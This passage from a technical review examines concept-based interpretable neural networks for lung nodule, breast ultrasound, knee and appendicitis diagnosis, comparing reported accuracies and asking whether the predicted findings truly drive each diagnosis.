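The last column follows from the label counts. Calling every nodule solid would give higher accuracy on texture than the network achieved, although the AUROC shows that the network does tell solid nodules from the rest. This is partly because the weighted loss lowers accuracy on common answers to catch more of the rare ones. For sphericity, the network was hardly better than guessing. The labels may be partly at fault. In one published example, the readers' label is "round" and the network's prediction differs. Shen and colleagues point out that the nodule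 looks round in the usual horizontal slice but elongated in the other two planes.

The paper also reports two failures. In one, the network correctly classifies a nodule as benign but gets four of its five concepts wrong (margin, texture, sphericity and subtlety). In the other, it gets all five concepts right but classifies a benign nodule as malignant.

The second failure could happen even in a network that used only the concepts, because five yes/no answers allow only 32 combinations, and benign and malignant nodules can easily share one. The first failure is a bigger problem for the claim that the concepts explain the diagnosis, since a radiologist would see a correct diagnosis supported by four false statements. The diagnosis may have come from something the concepts leave out. Shen and colleagues list nodule size and location among the informative features that have no branch, and at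 least size is available to the malignancy layer through the shared features.

### Capsules for concepts

In *Encoding Visual Attributes in Capsules for Explainable Medical Diagnoses*, LaLonde, Torigian and Bagci (2019) tried to tie the diagnosis more closely to the concepts. Their network, X-Caps, is a capsule network, which handles numbers in groups called capsules. In the original capsule network, CapsNet, the length of a capsule's vector represents how strongly the network detects something, such as a handwritten 5, and its direction can represent details such as stroke thickness.

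X-Caps has six capsules, one each for subtlety, sphericity, margin, lobulation, spiculation and texture. Each capsule outputs a vector of 16 numbers, and training fits the vector's length to the readers' average grade for that concept. In CapsNet, each lower-level capsule divides its output among the capsules above it, which suits digits because a 5 can't also be a 3. A nodule can be both spiculated and lobulated, so LaLonde and colleagues let each connection take any strength between 0 and 1, independently of the others.

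A final layer computes malignancy from all 96 numbers in the six capsules. Its training target is a bell curve fitted to the readers' malignancy ratings, which is wider the more they disagreed. Another branch reconstructs the nodule from the capsules, with everything outside the nodule set to zero.

The malignancy prediction comes solely from vectors whose lengths are concept scores, as LaLonde and colleagues stress, but the final layer also uses the vectors' directions. Suppose a simplified spiculation capsule has two numbers, and the final layer multiplies the first by 2 and the second by −1. The vectors (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8) both give a spiculation score of 0.8, but the first adds 1.6 to the malignancy score and the second subtracts 0.8. With 16 numbers per capsule, many more such differences are possible, and training the network to redraw nodules encourages it to use them, because six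 scores don't contain enough information to draw a nodule.

X-Caps predicted malignancy to within one grade of the readers' score for 86.4% of nodules, against 77.0% for CapsNet. By the same criterion, its concept accuracies ranged from 70.7% for lobulation to 93.1% for texture. This criterion is lenient, because a network that always predicted 3 for malignancy would be counted as correct for every nodule with a mean rating between 2 and 4. The figures are therefore not comparable with those of Shen and colleagues, although LaLonde and colleagues compare them and conclude that X-Caps models the concepts far better.

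It is also unclear how much of the improvement over CapsNet is due to the concepts, because LaLonde and colleagues report no version without the concept labels. Other parts of the design affected accuracy, which fell to 83.1% when X-Caps learned the mean malignancy rating instead of the bell curve, to 80.3% without the redrawing, and to 80.7% with CapsNet's original connections.

### Adding example images

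A concept score may be wrong, and the number alone doesn't help a radiologist judge whether it is. *Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information* (Gallée, Beer and Götz, 2023) therefore extends X-Caps with example images, called prototypes. Its network, Proto-Caps, has a capsule for each of the eight characteristics in LIDC-IDRI and learns two prototypes for each possible value, so it learns ten for spiculation, which has five grades.

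Each prototype starts as a random vector with the same dimensions as a capsule. One loss term pulls each nodule's capsule towards the nearest prototype with the correct grade, and another pushes it away from prototypes with other grades. Every ten passes through the training data, the program replaces each prototype with the most similar capsule from a real training nodule and stores that nodule's image. For a new nodule, Proto-Caps finds the nearest prototype for each concept, reports its grade and shows its image. If the image for "marked spiculation" shows long spikes and the patient's nodule is smooth, the radiologist has reason to doubt the score.

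Proto-Caps then computes malignancy from the vectors of the eight chosen prototypes, according to *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024), a study in which six radiologists used the network. Much less information can therefore bypass the concepts than in X-Caps. For any given set of eight grades, the malignancy layer can receive at most 2⁸ = 256 different inputs, because each grade is represented by one of two prototypes.

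Proto-Caps predicted malignancy within one grade of the readers' score for 93.0% of nodules. For the concepts, this figure ranged from 87.9% (lobulation) to 99.8% (internal structure). The highest concept figures mean little, because nearly every nodule's internal structure is soft tissue and the calcification codes are not grades, so calling a nodule centrally calcified (code 5) when it has no calcium (code 6) counts as correct.

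The successor, HierViT, replaces the capsules with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and calculates how each patch relates to the others. In *Hierarchical Vision Transformer with Prototypes for Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, Gallée, Beer and Götz (2025) give each concept its own transformer layer, which also produces a heat map for that concept. The diagnosis branch takes these layers' full output vectors as input. HierViT reached 94.8% for malignancy. It normally uses its prototypes only for display. Computing the diagnosis from them, as Proto-Caps does, lowered the figure to 94.4%.

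### Breast ultrasound and BI-RADS

For breast ultrasound, developers can take concepts directly from the BI-RADS vocabulary. In *BI-RADS-Net*, Zhang, Vakanski and Xian (2021) trained a network on 1,192 images (727 of benign tumours and 465 of malignant ones) from two public collections. They cropped each image to a square before shrinking it, because squeezing a wide rectangle into a square can make an oval tumour look round, so that its shape label is wrong.

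BI-RADS-Net has eleven tasks. Five predict the main descriptors: shape, orientation, margin, echo pattern and posterior features (the shadow or brightening behind the mass). Four more each predict one term for an uncircumscribed margin, such as angular or spiculated. Another predicts the likelihood of malignancy as a percentage, using a typical value for the radiologist's BI-RADS category as the target, such as 30% for category 4B. The last classifies the mass as benign or malignant. This diagnosis task has the largest single weight in the loss, 0.5, but the nine descriptor tasks have a combined weight of 1.4.

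The likelihood branch takes in both the descriptor outputs and the shared features, and the diagnosis branch combines the shared features with those of the other branches. The image can therefore affect the diagnosis without passing through the descriptors. Another loss term penalises the network when its likelihood and diagnosis do not match each other in the way their labels do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors can treat disagreement between branches as a sign that a prediction is uncertain. This sign is weaker for the likelihood and diagnosis, because the network has been trained to make them agree.

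Diagnostic accuracy was 86.4% with the diagnosis branch alone. It rose to 87.8% after adding the margin tasks, then to 88.3% with shape and orientation, 88.7% with the other two descriptors and 88.9% with the likelihood. The whole improvement amounts to about 30 more correct diagnoses among the 1,192 images, and the last step to two or three. Accuracy on the five main descriptors ranged from 81.6% to 87.3%.

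*Post-Hoc Explainability of BI-RADS Descriptors* (Karimzadeh, Vakanski and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor, MT-BI-RADS, which replaces the likelihood task with one that outlines the tumour. It also feeds the merged descriptor predictions into the diagnosis branch and uses Shapley values, from game theory, to calculate how much each descriptor contributed. A descriptor's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it is added, across every order in which the descriptors could be added. Suppose the cancer score is 0.3 with no descriptors, 0.7 with the margin alone, 0.5 with the shape alone and 0.8 with both. The margin adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.35. The same calculation gives 0.15 for the shape.

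Shapley values for the descriptors describe the network's own calculation, which a list of findings does not, and they can reveal when that calculation is odd. For one malignant tumour, brightness similar to fat counted towards cancer, which Karimzadeh and colleagues note is not a typical sign of malignancy. But the values do not show why the network predicted those descriptors, or what information it might have taken from the image without going through them.

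MT-BI-RADS was 91.3% accurate, compared with 90.0% for BI-RADS-Net on the same data. Its sensitivity was higher (94.0% against 92.3%) and its specificity lower (85.8% against 88.5%), while the descriptor accuracies barely differed. Karimzadeh and colleagues added 994 images from a third collection, using only its malignant tumours. More than two thirds of the malignant images therefore come from a collection that contributed no benign ones. A network could score well by recognising the look of that collection, and its descriptor predictions would not show that it was doing so.

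A later network, presented in *Deep Learning for Describing Breast Ultrasound Images with BI-RADS Terms* (Carrilero-Mardones, Parras-Jurado and colleagues, 2024), finds, describes and classifies tumours. The study used one radiologist's descriptions of 749 nodules. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IBUS, a system built with data from 9,941 patients. IBUS takes radiologists' BI-RADS descriptions of the tumour as input, instead of producing them as output, and combines them with the image.

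IBUS had an AUROC of 0.824 on 14 datasets not used in training, and 0.781 after retraining without the margin descriptors. For one cancer, deleting the word "indistinct" from the description lowered the predicted probability of malignancy by 0.744. The diagnosis clearly depends on the concepts, but a radiologist has to supply them, so the system does not produce its own description of the tumour's appearance.

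### The effect of concept labels on accuracy

Four of these networks have a version without concept labels for comparison:

| Network | Measure for the diagnosis | Without concept labels | With concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | AUROC | 0.847 | 0.856 |
| BI-RADS-Net | Accuracy | 86.4% | 88.9% |
| Proto-Caps | Within one grade | 92.4% | 93.0% |
| HierViT | Within one grade | 93.7% | 94.8% |

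The labels helped in every comparison, but in the first two, the networks trained without them also lacked the concept branches, so a larger network may account for part of the gain. The Proto-Caps and HierViT comparisons kept the same design and withheld only the labels. Their gains of 0.6 and 1.1 percentage points are no bigger than the variation between test folds, which had standard deviations of 1.0 to 2.5 points.

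Extra tasks can also lower diagnostic accuracy. HierViT also learns to outline the nodule, and its malignancy accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.6% when Gallée and colleagues removed that task. Proto-Caps was less accurate when trained with concept labels for 1% of the nodules (90.2%) than with none. The safest interpretation is that concept labels usually don't reduce diagnostic accuracy and may improve it slightly.

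When Proto-Caps is trained without concept labels, its eight capsules have no assigned meaning, and Gallée and colleagues note that people can't understand them. Yet the diagnosis is almost as accurate as with the labels. The network can evidently learn its own features for predicting malignancy, and adding concept labels does not guarantee that it will stop using them.

### Overwriting a concept score

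Koh and colleagues observed that overwriting a concept score in a plain multi-task network (c ← x → y) leaves the diagnosis unchanged. The network computes the diagnosis as a function f(h) of the shared features, without using the concept scores, so a developer could delete the concept branches after training without changing any diagnosis.

The concept labels influenced the diagnosis during training by shaping the shared layers. But for an individual patient, the list of findings is a separate output from the same image and may not include the reasons for the diagnosis. The list can still prompt a radiologist to check the scan again, for example if it includes calcium they overlooked.

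The more elaborate networks differ in what overwriting a score would do:

| Network | What the diagnosis is based on | Effect of overwriting a concept score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multi-task network | Shared features | None |
| Shen and colleagues | Shared features and inner layers of the concept branches | None |
| X-Caps | Whole capsule vectors | None, unless someone also changes the vector |
| Proto-Caps | Vectors of the nearest prototypes | None, unless someone also swaps the prototype |
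| HierViT | Output vectors of the concept layers | None, unless someone also swaps the vector |
| BI-RADS-Net | Shared features and the other branches | Can change the likelihood of malignancy and, through it, the diagnosis |

In the networks that use vectors, correcting a concept means choosing a new vector, and the many vectors that correspond to "no spiculation" can lead to different diagnoses. In HierViT, Gallée and colleagues replaced the vector of each wrongly predicted concept with a typical prototype for the correct grade. Malignancy accuracy rose from 94.8% to at most 95.6%, even though the experiment used the readers' labels to find and fix the errors. Either few of the wrong diagnoses were due to wrong concepts, or replacing the vectors also removed information that the diagnosis needed.

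### Errors that occur together

Supporters of multi-task networks can reply that the shared layers link the concept predictions to the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues argue that because every branch of BI-RADS-Net uses the same features, the descriptors explain the features behind the diagnosis. If so, a network that predicts the wrong margin should also tend to get the diagnosis wrong, and a radiologist could treat a wrong concept as a warning.

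Gallée and colleagues looked for this link in Proto-Caps, using logistic regression to predict whether a diagnosis was correct from whether the concepts were correct. They report a strong relationship, with an accuracy of 0.93. But 93.0% of the network's diagnoses were correct, so always guessing "correct" and ignoring the concepts would also be right about 93% of the time. Unless the analysis gave right and wrong diagnoses equal weight, this figure is no evidence of a link.

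The results for HierViT are more informative, because Gallée and colleagues measured its malignancy accuracy separately for the nodules on which it got each concept wrong. When calcification was wrong, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 52.6%. It was 89.7% when spiculation was wrong, and between 93.0% and 93.8% for margin, lobulation and sphericity. When texture or subtlety was wrong, accuracy rose to 98.1% and 96.9% respectively. An error on calcification is therefore a useful warning that the diagnosis may also be wrong, but an error on spiculation is only a slight warning, and errors on the other concepts are almost no warning.

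Even a strong association between concept errors and diagnostic errors would not show that the diagnosis uses the concept, because a poor image can cause errors in both. Suppose 200 of 1,000 scans are blurred, and each scan shows one nodule. The network gets spiculation and the diagnosis each wrong on 30% of blurred scans and 5% of clear ones, and within each group the two kinds of error are independent. It then misdiagnoses 20 of the 100 nodules with a spiculation error (20%) and 80 of the other 900 (9%), although neither output affects the other.

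The calcification result could have a similar cause. Most nodules contain no calcium, so most of the errors probably occur on the few that do. If the early layers don't detect the calcium, a harmless nodule looks like an ordinary solid one, and both the calcification score and the diagnosis are wrong.

Sharing layers makes the same features available to every branch but does not force the branches to use the same ones. If h contains one number that tracks spicules and another that tracks diameter, the concept branch can use the first and the diagnosis branch the second.

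High accuracy on both outputs cannot rule this out. *FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested networks on computer-drawn nodules whose malignancy grade follows a known rule. A plain multi-task network trained on 1,800 drawings graded every test image within one point of the truth, and its concept accuracy averaged 99.9%. Under part of the rule, an oval outline raises the grade of a nodule with no internal structure and lowers the grade of a nodule that has one. The tested networks generally learned the effect of an oval outline only for nodules without internal structure.

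Using drawings, Gallée and colleagues could also change one feature without changing the rest of the nodule. For most features, the predicted malignancy changed roughly as the rule required, in the plain multi-task networks as well as the others. The diagnosis in the plain multi-task networks therefore responds to spicules in the image, even though it cannot respond to the spiculation score that these networks report.

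## Networks that compute the diagnosis from concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has the form f(g(x)), where g predicts concept scores from the scan x and f predicts the diagnosis from those scores alone. Two scans with identical concept scores therefore get the same diagnosis, even if they differ in other ways. A plain multi-task network does not compute its diagnosis from the findings it reports, so a developer could delete those findings without changing any diagnosis.

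An ordinary classifier can become a CBM with few changes. Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to output k numbers, one per concept, and add a loss that pushes each number towards the matching concept label. The layers up to and including this one become g, and the remaining layers become f. Concept labels are needed only for training, because the network predicts the concepts for new patients.

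### Independent, sequential and joint training

Developers can train the two stages in three ways. Here Lⱼ is the loss for concept j and L_y the loss for the diagnosis. For one image x with true concepts c and true diagnosis y, the training program minimises these losses:

| Training | Loss for the concept predictor g | Loss for the diagnosis predictor f |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Σⱼ Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ) | L_y(f(c), y) |
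| Sequential | Σⱼ Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ) | L_y(f(g(x)), y), with g fixed |
| Joint | L_y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ) | The same loss, at the same time |

In independent training, f learns from the readers' concept labels rather than g's predictions. Deng and colleagues fitted their nodule equation this way. In sequential training, the developers train g first, then train f on g's predictions, including its mistakes. In joint training, errors in the diagnosis also change g's weights, so the concept scores can shift in whatever direction improves the diagnosis.

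The joint loss has the same form as the multi-task loss, but the diagnosis now comes from the concept scores instead of the shared features. The weight λ controls how closely those scores must match their labels. The earlier nodule had a diagnosis loss of 0.46 and concept losses of 0.11 and 0.51. With λ = 1, the concepts contribute 0.62 to a total of 1.08. With λ = 0.01, they contribute 0.006, so predicting both concepts perfectly would reduce the total only as much as raising the predicted chance of cancer from 63% to 63.4%. Training then does little to keep the scores accurate. As λ approaches zero, the joint network becomes an ordinary classifier with a narrow layer, and with a very large λ it behaves like a sequentially trained network.

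### Soft and hard concepts

Developers must also choose whether g passes soft or hard concepts to f. Soft concepts are the scores themselves, such as 0.9 for spiculation. Hard concepts are categories derived from the scores, such as "yes" for 0.5 or higher. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, call the two versions fuzzy and Boolean CBMs, respectively.

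Hard concepts discard the uncertainty in a prediction. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes", so f receives the same input for a doubtful spicule as for an obvious one. Hard concepts also make joint training awkward, because a tiny change in g's weights almost never changes a yes/no value, so the derivatives don't show how to adjust g. Soft scores avoid both problems, but their exact values can carry information about the diagnosis that the concept label does not contain, which is known as leakage.

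Some CBMs pass on the logit, ln(P / (1 − P)), instead of the probability P. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 have logits of 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9, so f can respond to differences in confidence that barely change the probability. Koh and colleagues' jointly trained CBM for identifying birds from photographs misclassified 19.9% of the birds when it used logits. The error rose to 22.4% with probabilities, perhaps because restricting scores to the range from 0 to 1 makes training harder.

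Independent training can misweight soft concepts because f is trained on true labels, such as 1 for a spiculated nodule and 0 for a smooth one, but in use it receives predictions, which are rarely so clear-cut. Suppose g always outputs 0.7 for spiculated nodules and 0.3 for smooth ones. The nodule equation adds 1.509 to the log-odds of cancer for a step from 0 to 1, but only 0.60 for the step from 0.3 to 0.7, even though the scores separate the two groups perfectly. Sequential training would raise the weight to about 3.8 and recover the full difference. It would also shrink the weight of a concept that g predicts badly, whereas independent training weights every concept as if a radiologist had supplied it.

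Hard concepts give f inputs in the same format as its training data, but some of the values will still be wrong. Independent training fits f to true concept labels, so the mismatch disappears only when a radiologist replaces the predictions with true labels.

### Bottlenecks for knee arthritis

Koh and colleagues compared the three schemes on the 36,369 knee observations from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, using ten concepts and the four-level severity scale. They split the data by person, with 2,456 people for training, 421 for validation and 1,295 for testing. The concept predictor was a ResNet-18, a standard image network already trained on everyday photographs. They retrained its last 12 convolutional layers and added a layer that outputs the ten concepts. The diagnosis predictor was a small three-layer network, and λ was 1 for joint training.

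| Network | Severity RMSE | Concept RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| CBM, sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| CBM, joint | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Multi-task | 0.425 | – |
| Standard, with a ten-number layer | 0.441 | 0.680, by probe |
| Standard, without that layer | 0.443 | – |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the severity grade. The sequential and joint CBMs had a mean squared error about 10% lower than the standard network with the same layers, so the improvement must come from the concept labels. Across training runs from different random starting points, the error varied by ±0.004 for these two CBMs and ±0.006 for the standard network, and the ranges do not overlap. They do not include the uncertainty from testing on one group of patients. The independent CBM varied much more, by ±0.024. The multi-task network was nearly as accurate as the best CBMs, and its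 range of ±0.010 includes their result. The gain therefore seems to come from learning the concepts, whether or not the diagnosis passes through them.

Severity errors are in grades, but concept errors are in standard deviations, because Koh and colleagues rescaled each concept to a standard deviation of 1. A concept RMSE of 0.53 therefore means a typical error of about half a standard deviation. Predicting the average for every knee would give an RMSE of about 1. Some of the improvement over that baseline may come from recognising healthy knees, since people without arthritis automatically received zeros.

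The standard network has no concept outputs, so Koh and colleagues trained linear probes, which estimate each concept from a weighted sum of the finished network's internal values. The best probes' estimates had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true concepts, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck networks. The standard network therefore holds some information about bone spurs and joint spaces, and a more complex probe might recover more of it.

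Training with concepts also required fewer patients. A sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the data matched the standard network trained on all of it. However, the CBM used more than twice as many labels, because each knee in its training set had ten concept labels as well as a severity grade. Koh and colleagues suggest that this is worthwhile when adding patients would require an invasive or expensive procedure, but a doctor who is already reading a scan can add labels at little extra cost.

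They also worked out when such savings should occur in a much simpler setting, where both stages are linear, the model is correct and the training set is very large:

(excess error of the CBM) / (excess error of the standard model) ≤ ((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

The excess error is the error beyond what the best possible model would make. Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input values, σ_C² is the noise in the concepts, and σ_Y² is the noise left in the diagnosis once the concepts are known. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the diagnosis, the ratio is at most 0.10. With equal noise, the bound rises to about 0.5. A bottleneck therefore helps most when there are few concepts and their labels are less noisy than the diagnosis. The knee labels may not meet the second condition, because one reader graded most of the concepts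 while at least two graded severity.

Adding concepts can make a model less accurate. When Koh and colleagues included rare findings such as cysts, which they later dropped, the severity predictions became less accurate.

The bird experiment shows that a bottleneck can also reduce accuracy. A standard network misidentified 17.5% of birds from 200 species. The joint CBM, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, misidentified 19.9%, and the sequential and independent ones about 24%. Joint training, for which Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01, closed most of the gap with the standard network because it could alter the concept scores to suit the species labels.

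In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species one kind of scenery in training and a different kind in testing. The standard network's error rose to 62.7%, while the CBMs' error was between 48% and 50%. Many species share each concept, such as black wings, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds and the scenery was a poor clue to it. A bottleneck may also make a medical network less dependent on accidental patterns, such as a hospital's scanner settings, but only if those patterns correlate more strongly with the diagnosis than with the concepts. If one hospital supplied most of the cancers, it would also have supplied most of the spiculated nodules, and g could learn to recognise the hospital instead of the spiculation. Koh and colleagues don't expect just any set of concepts to provide protection.

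### Choosing the diagnosis predictor

A concept-bottleneck model (CBM) explains its diagnosis only as well as people can follow f, the function that computes the diagnosis from the concepts. According to the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026), developers typically restrict f to a linear or monotonic form. In a monotonic predictor, a higher score for a finding such as spiculation can never lower the predicted risk.

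A linear predictor multiplies each concept score by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so each product is that concept's contribution. Suppose g gives the 15 mm nodule scores of 0.9 for spiculation, 0.2 for lobulation and 0.1 for calcification, and f is the nodule equation. The table also shows the contributions relative to an imaginary typical nodule:

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution | Typical score | Contribution relative to typical |
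|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (mm) | 15 | 0.091 | +1.37 | 20 | −0.46 |
| Spiculated | 0.9 | 1.509 | +1.36 | 0.5 | +0.60 |
| Lobulated | 0.2 | 1.045 | +0.21 | 0.5 | −0.31 |
| Calcified | 0.1 | −1.687 | −0.17 | 0.3 | +0.34 |

The contributions in the fourth column and the constant of −2.347 add up to log-odds of 0.42, a 60% probability of cancer. Size and spiculation appear equally important in that column because its baseline is a nodule 0 mm wide. Compared with the typical nodule, which has a 56% probability of cancer, this one is rather small, which lowers the probability, and lacks calcium, which raises it. Both columns describe the same calculation exactly, so an explanation by contributions is clear only if it includes the baseline.

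Linear weights can also mislead when concepts are correlated. For example, readers who rate a nodule as heavily spiculated often rate its margin as poorly defined. If two concepts nearly always change together, training can divide the weight between them in many ways with almost the same accuracy, and may give one of them the wrong sign.

An additive predictor replaces each product with a curve:

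score = b + s₁(c₁) + s₂(c₂) + … + sₖ(cₖ)

Each curve sⱼ can have any shape, and a radiologist can inspect it as a graph. The curve for diameter might rise steeply up to 20 mm and then flatten. Calcification can have a separate value for each pattern, so that popcorn-like deposits lower the score and off-centre specks do not. A single weight on the LIDC-IDRI codes could not do this. An additive predictor still sums the contributions to get the score, so the effect of one finding cannot depend on another. It could not learn the rule in the artificial nodules of Gallée and colleagues, where an oval outline raises the malignancy grade of some nodules and lowers that of others.

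A decision tree handles such cases by applying a series of tests. It might first check for popcorn-like calcium and call the nodule benign if there is any. Otherwise, it might check whether the diameter is above 8 mm, then whether the spiculation grade is at least 3. The explanation is the nodule's path through the tree, which resembles a clinical guideline. The disadvantage is that nodules of 7.9 mm and 8.1 mm may end up on different branches. A random forest smooths out these jumps by averaging many trees, but no single path explains the result.

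A small neural network can represent almost any relationship between the concepts and the diagnosis. The network Koh and colleagues used for knees has about 3,150 weights, while a linear predictor for ten concepts would have eleven numbers. Nobody can read an explanation from the network's weights, but a radiologist can change an input and see, for example, that the network would not have predicted severe arthritis if the joint space had been normal. Shapley values can also divide the score among the concepts. In the knee experiment, a linear predictor was about as accurate as the small network as long as nobody corrected the concepts.

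Some developers use a noisy-OR, a formula in which any one finding can be enough to make the diagnosis likely.

*Integration of Radiomics and Tumor Biomarkers in Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (Brocki and Chung, 2023) tested five diagnosis predictors on 854 nodules from LIDC-IDRI. Its system, ConRad, uses eight predicted concepts and a set of computer measurements.

| Diagnosis predictor | Accuracy |
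|---|---|
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 89.7% |
| Logistic regression with the Lasso | 89.6% |
| Support vector machine, straight boundary | 89.3% |
| Logistic regression | 89.2% |
| Random forest | 88.1% |

A support vector machine separates benign from malignant nodules with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, and logistic regression is a linear predictor, like the nodule equation. The best and worst predictors differed by about 14 nodules. The most flexible predictors had no clear advantage, so a developer with similar data could choose the easiest one to read.

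### Incomplete sets of concepts

However good f is, it cannot use information that the concepts omit. In *Interpretable and intervenable ultrasonography-based machine learning models for pediatric appendicitis*, Marcinkevičs, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues (2023) give a formal condition for completeness, which is that the image x and the diagnosis y must be independent given the concepts c. This means that someone who already knew every true concept value could not predict the diagnosis better by also looking at the image.

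The knee concepts come close to meeting this condition because they are the findings that define the KL grade, but most diagnoses have no such definition. A concept set may also be too small to distinguish all the classes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues test their networks on face photographs with six yes/no concepts and up to 256 classes. Six hard concepts allow only 64 combinations, so even perfect concept predictions could not separate all the classes.

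Comparing a CBM with a standard network does not measure completeness directly. The CBM may do worse because its concepts are incomplete or because g predicts them badly, and adding concepts helps only in the first case.

### Appendicitis on several ultrasound images

Marcinkevičs and colleagues faced both problems with 1,709 ultrasound images of 579 children and teenagers admitted to a hospital in Regensburg with suspected appendicitis. Each patient had between 1 and 15 images, and no image showed every finding. The nine yes/no concepts include a visible appendix, free fluid in the abdomen, inflamed surrounding tissue and a thickened bowel wall.

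The network applies the same ResNet-18 to each of a patient's images and merges the results before predicting the concepts. It can average them or use a long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that goes through the images in order and keeps a running summary. To help prevent the network from using measurement marks and other annotations to predict the answer, the team erased them from the images and filled the gaps with artificial texture.

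To cope with missing concepts, they added a side channel. A second set of layers computes extra features z from the images, and f receives both the concept scores and z. Without further constraints, z could simply duplicate the concepts. The team therefore trained another small network, called an adversary, to predict the concept scores from z, while training z to help the diagnosis and make the adversary fail:

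loss for z and f = L_y − λ × (error of the adversary)

The concept predictor is already fixed, so z cannot make the concept scores worse. The program then trains f again on the finished scores and features.

The networks predicted whether a patient had appendicitis, whether a surgeon operated and whether there were complications. These are the AUROCs, using an LSTM wherever a network combines several images:

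| Network | Appendicitis | Surgery | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one image | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| CBM, one image | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Standard, all images | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| CBM, all images | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| CBM with extra features, all images | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Using all the images made the CBM better at diagnosing appendicitis, and the extra features raised its AUROC further, to slightly above the standard network's. The exact ranking is uncertain because the test set was a tenth of the patients, or about 58 children, only about 15 of whom did not have appendicitis.

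Marcinkevičs and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the plain CBMs to a probably incomplete set of concepts. This is very plausible for surgery, since the surgeon also relied on laboratory tests and a physical examination, which not even the full images contain. For appendicitis, the nine concepts leave out the width of the appendix, although it was used to diagnose many of the patients. Pathologists confirmed the diagnosis in children who had an operation, but about 60% of the patients had none. They counted as having appendicitis if the appendix was at least 6 mm wide and they also scored high enough on a clinical checklist. The extra features may be measuring the width, but a doctor cannot tell because they have no names.

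Poor concept predictions probably matter as much as missing concepts. The CBM using all the images recognised a visible appendix well (AUROC 0.83) but was weak on free fluid (0.59) and no better than guessing on a thickened bowel wall (0.49), which only 8% of patients had. Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones raised the AUROC for appendicitis to about 0.85, higher than any network achieved from the images alone. The nine findings evidently contain more information about the diagnosis than the networks extracted, so a better concept predictor might have made the side channel less useful.

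### Concepts as vectors

A network whose bottleneck holds both named concepts and unnamed features is often called a hybrid CBM. Developers still build them for lung CT, as in *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* (2026). Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that the unnamed features weaken the effect of correcting a concept. Their alternative, the concept embedding model, represents each concept with a vector instead of adding unnamed features.

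For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, v⁺ for when the concept is present and v⁻ for when it is absent. From both vectors together, it calculates the probability p that the concept is present. It then mixes the vectors in that proportion and passes the result to f:

v = p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻

Suppose one nodule has the spiculation vectors v⁺ = (2, 0.5) and v⁻ = (−1, 0.5), and p is 0.9. The mixture is then (1.7, 0.5). A radiologist who sees that the nodule is smooth can set p to 0, so that f receives (−1, 0.5) instead. To prepare f for such corrections, the training program sometimes replaces p with the true label at random. The developers train the whole network jointly.

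Correcting a concept is therefore easier than in X-Caps, where someone would have to invent a new vector. But v⁺ and v⁻ depend on the image. Another nodule with p = 0.9 might have v⁺ = (0.5, 2) and the same v⁻, giving a mixture of (0.35, 1.85). Both nodules are listed as "spiculated, 0.9", yet f receives different numbers and may produce different diagnoses. The additional capacity makes up for missing concepts by allowing the vectors of the named concepts to encode unnamed information as well.

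Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Overcoming Interpretability and Accuracy Trade-off in Medical Imaging*, compared a standard network, a CBM and a concept embedding model on two medical datasets that lack detailed concept labels. Their accuracies were 83.4%, 79.9% and 83.9% respectively on images of skin disease, and 51.1%, 49.0% and 51.3% on a dataset of tumours. The concept embedding model's vectors recovered the accuracy that the CBM lost, but the comparison does not report how much the results vary between training runs.

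Their own design, coop-CBM, reached 84.0% and 53.4%. During training, it has an additional output that predicts the diagnosis directly from the image, as in a multi-task network. The final diagnosis still comes from the concept scores alone, with no side channel, so the additional output can help only by changing those scores. It may make them more accurate or add information about the diagnosis that the concept labels do not contain.

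### Extra concepts without names

Another response to missing concepts is to let the network learn new ones. *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wang, Hou and Chen, 2024) describes a network with a separate small layer for each concept, which picks out the image features relevant to it. The network scores each concept by comparing these features with a numerical encoding of the concept's name from a language model trained on clinical text. It then adds a few extra concepts without names or labels, whose encodings it learns itself.

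A similarity loss pushes the encodings of the extra concepts away from one another and from those of the known concepts. This is a weaker safeguard than the adversary in the appendicitis network because it compares the encodings, not the patients' scores. Two concepts with very different encodings can still produce scores that are correlated across patients.

Wang and colleagues varied the number of extra concepts on 2,635 nodules from LIDC-IDRI and 254 breast ultrasound images:

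| Extra concepts | Nodules, AUROC | Nodules, accuracy | Breast, AUROC | Breast, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.902 | 83.1% | 0.878 | 80.0% |
| 1 | 0.905 | 75.3% | 0.874 | 79.6% |
| 2 | 0.905 | 84.8% | 0.885 | 79.2% |
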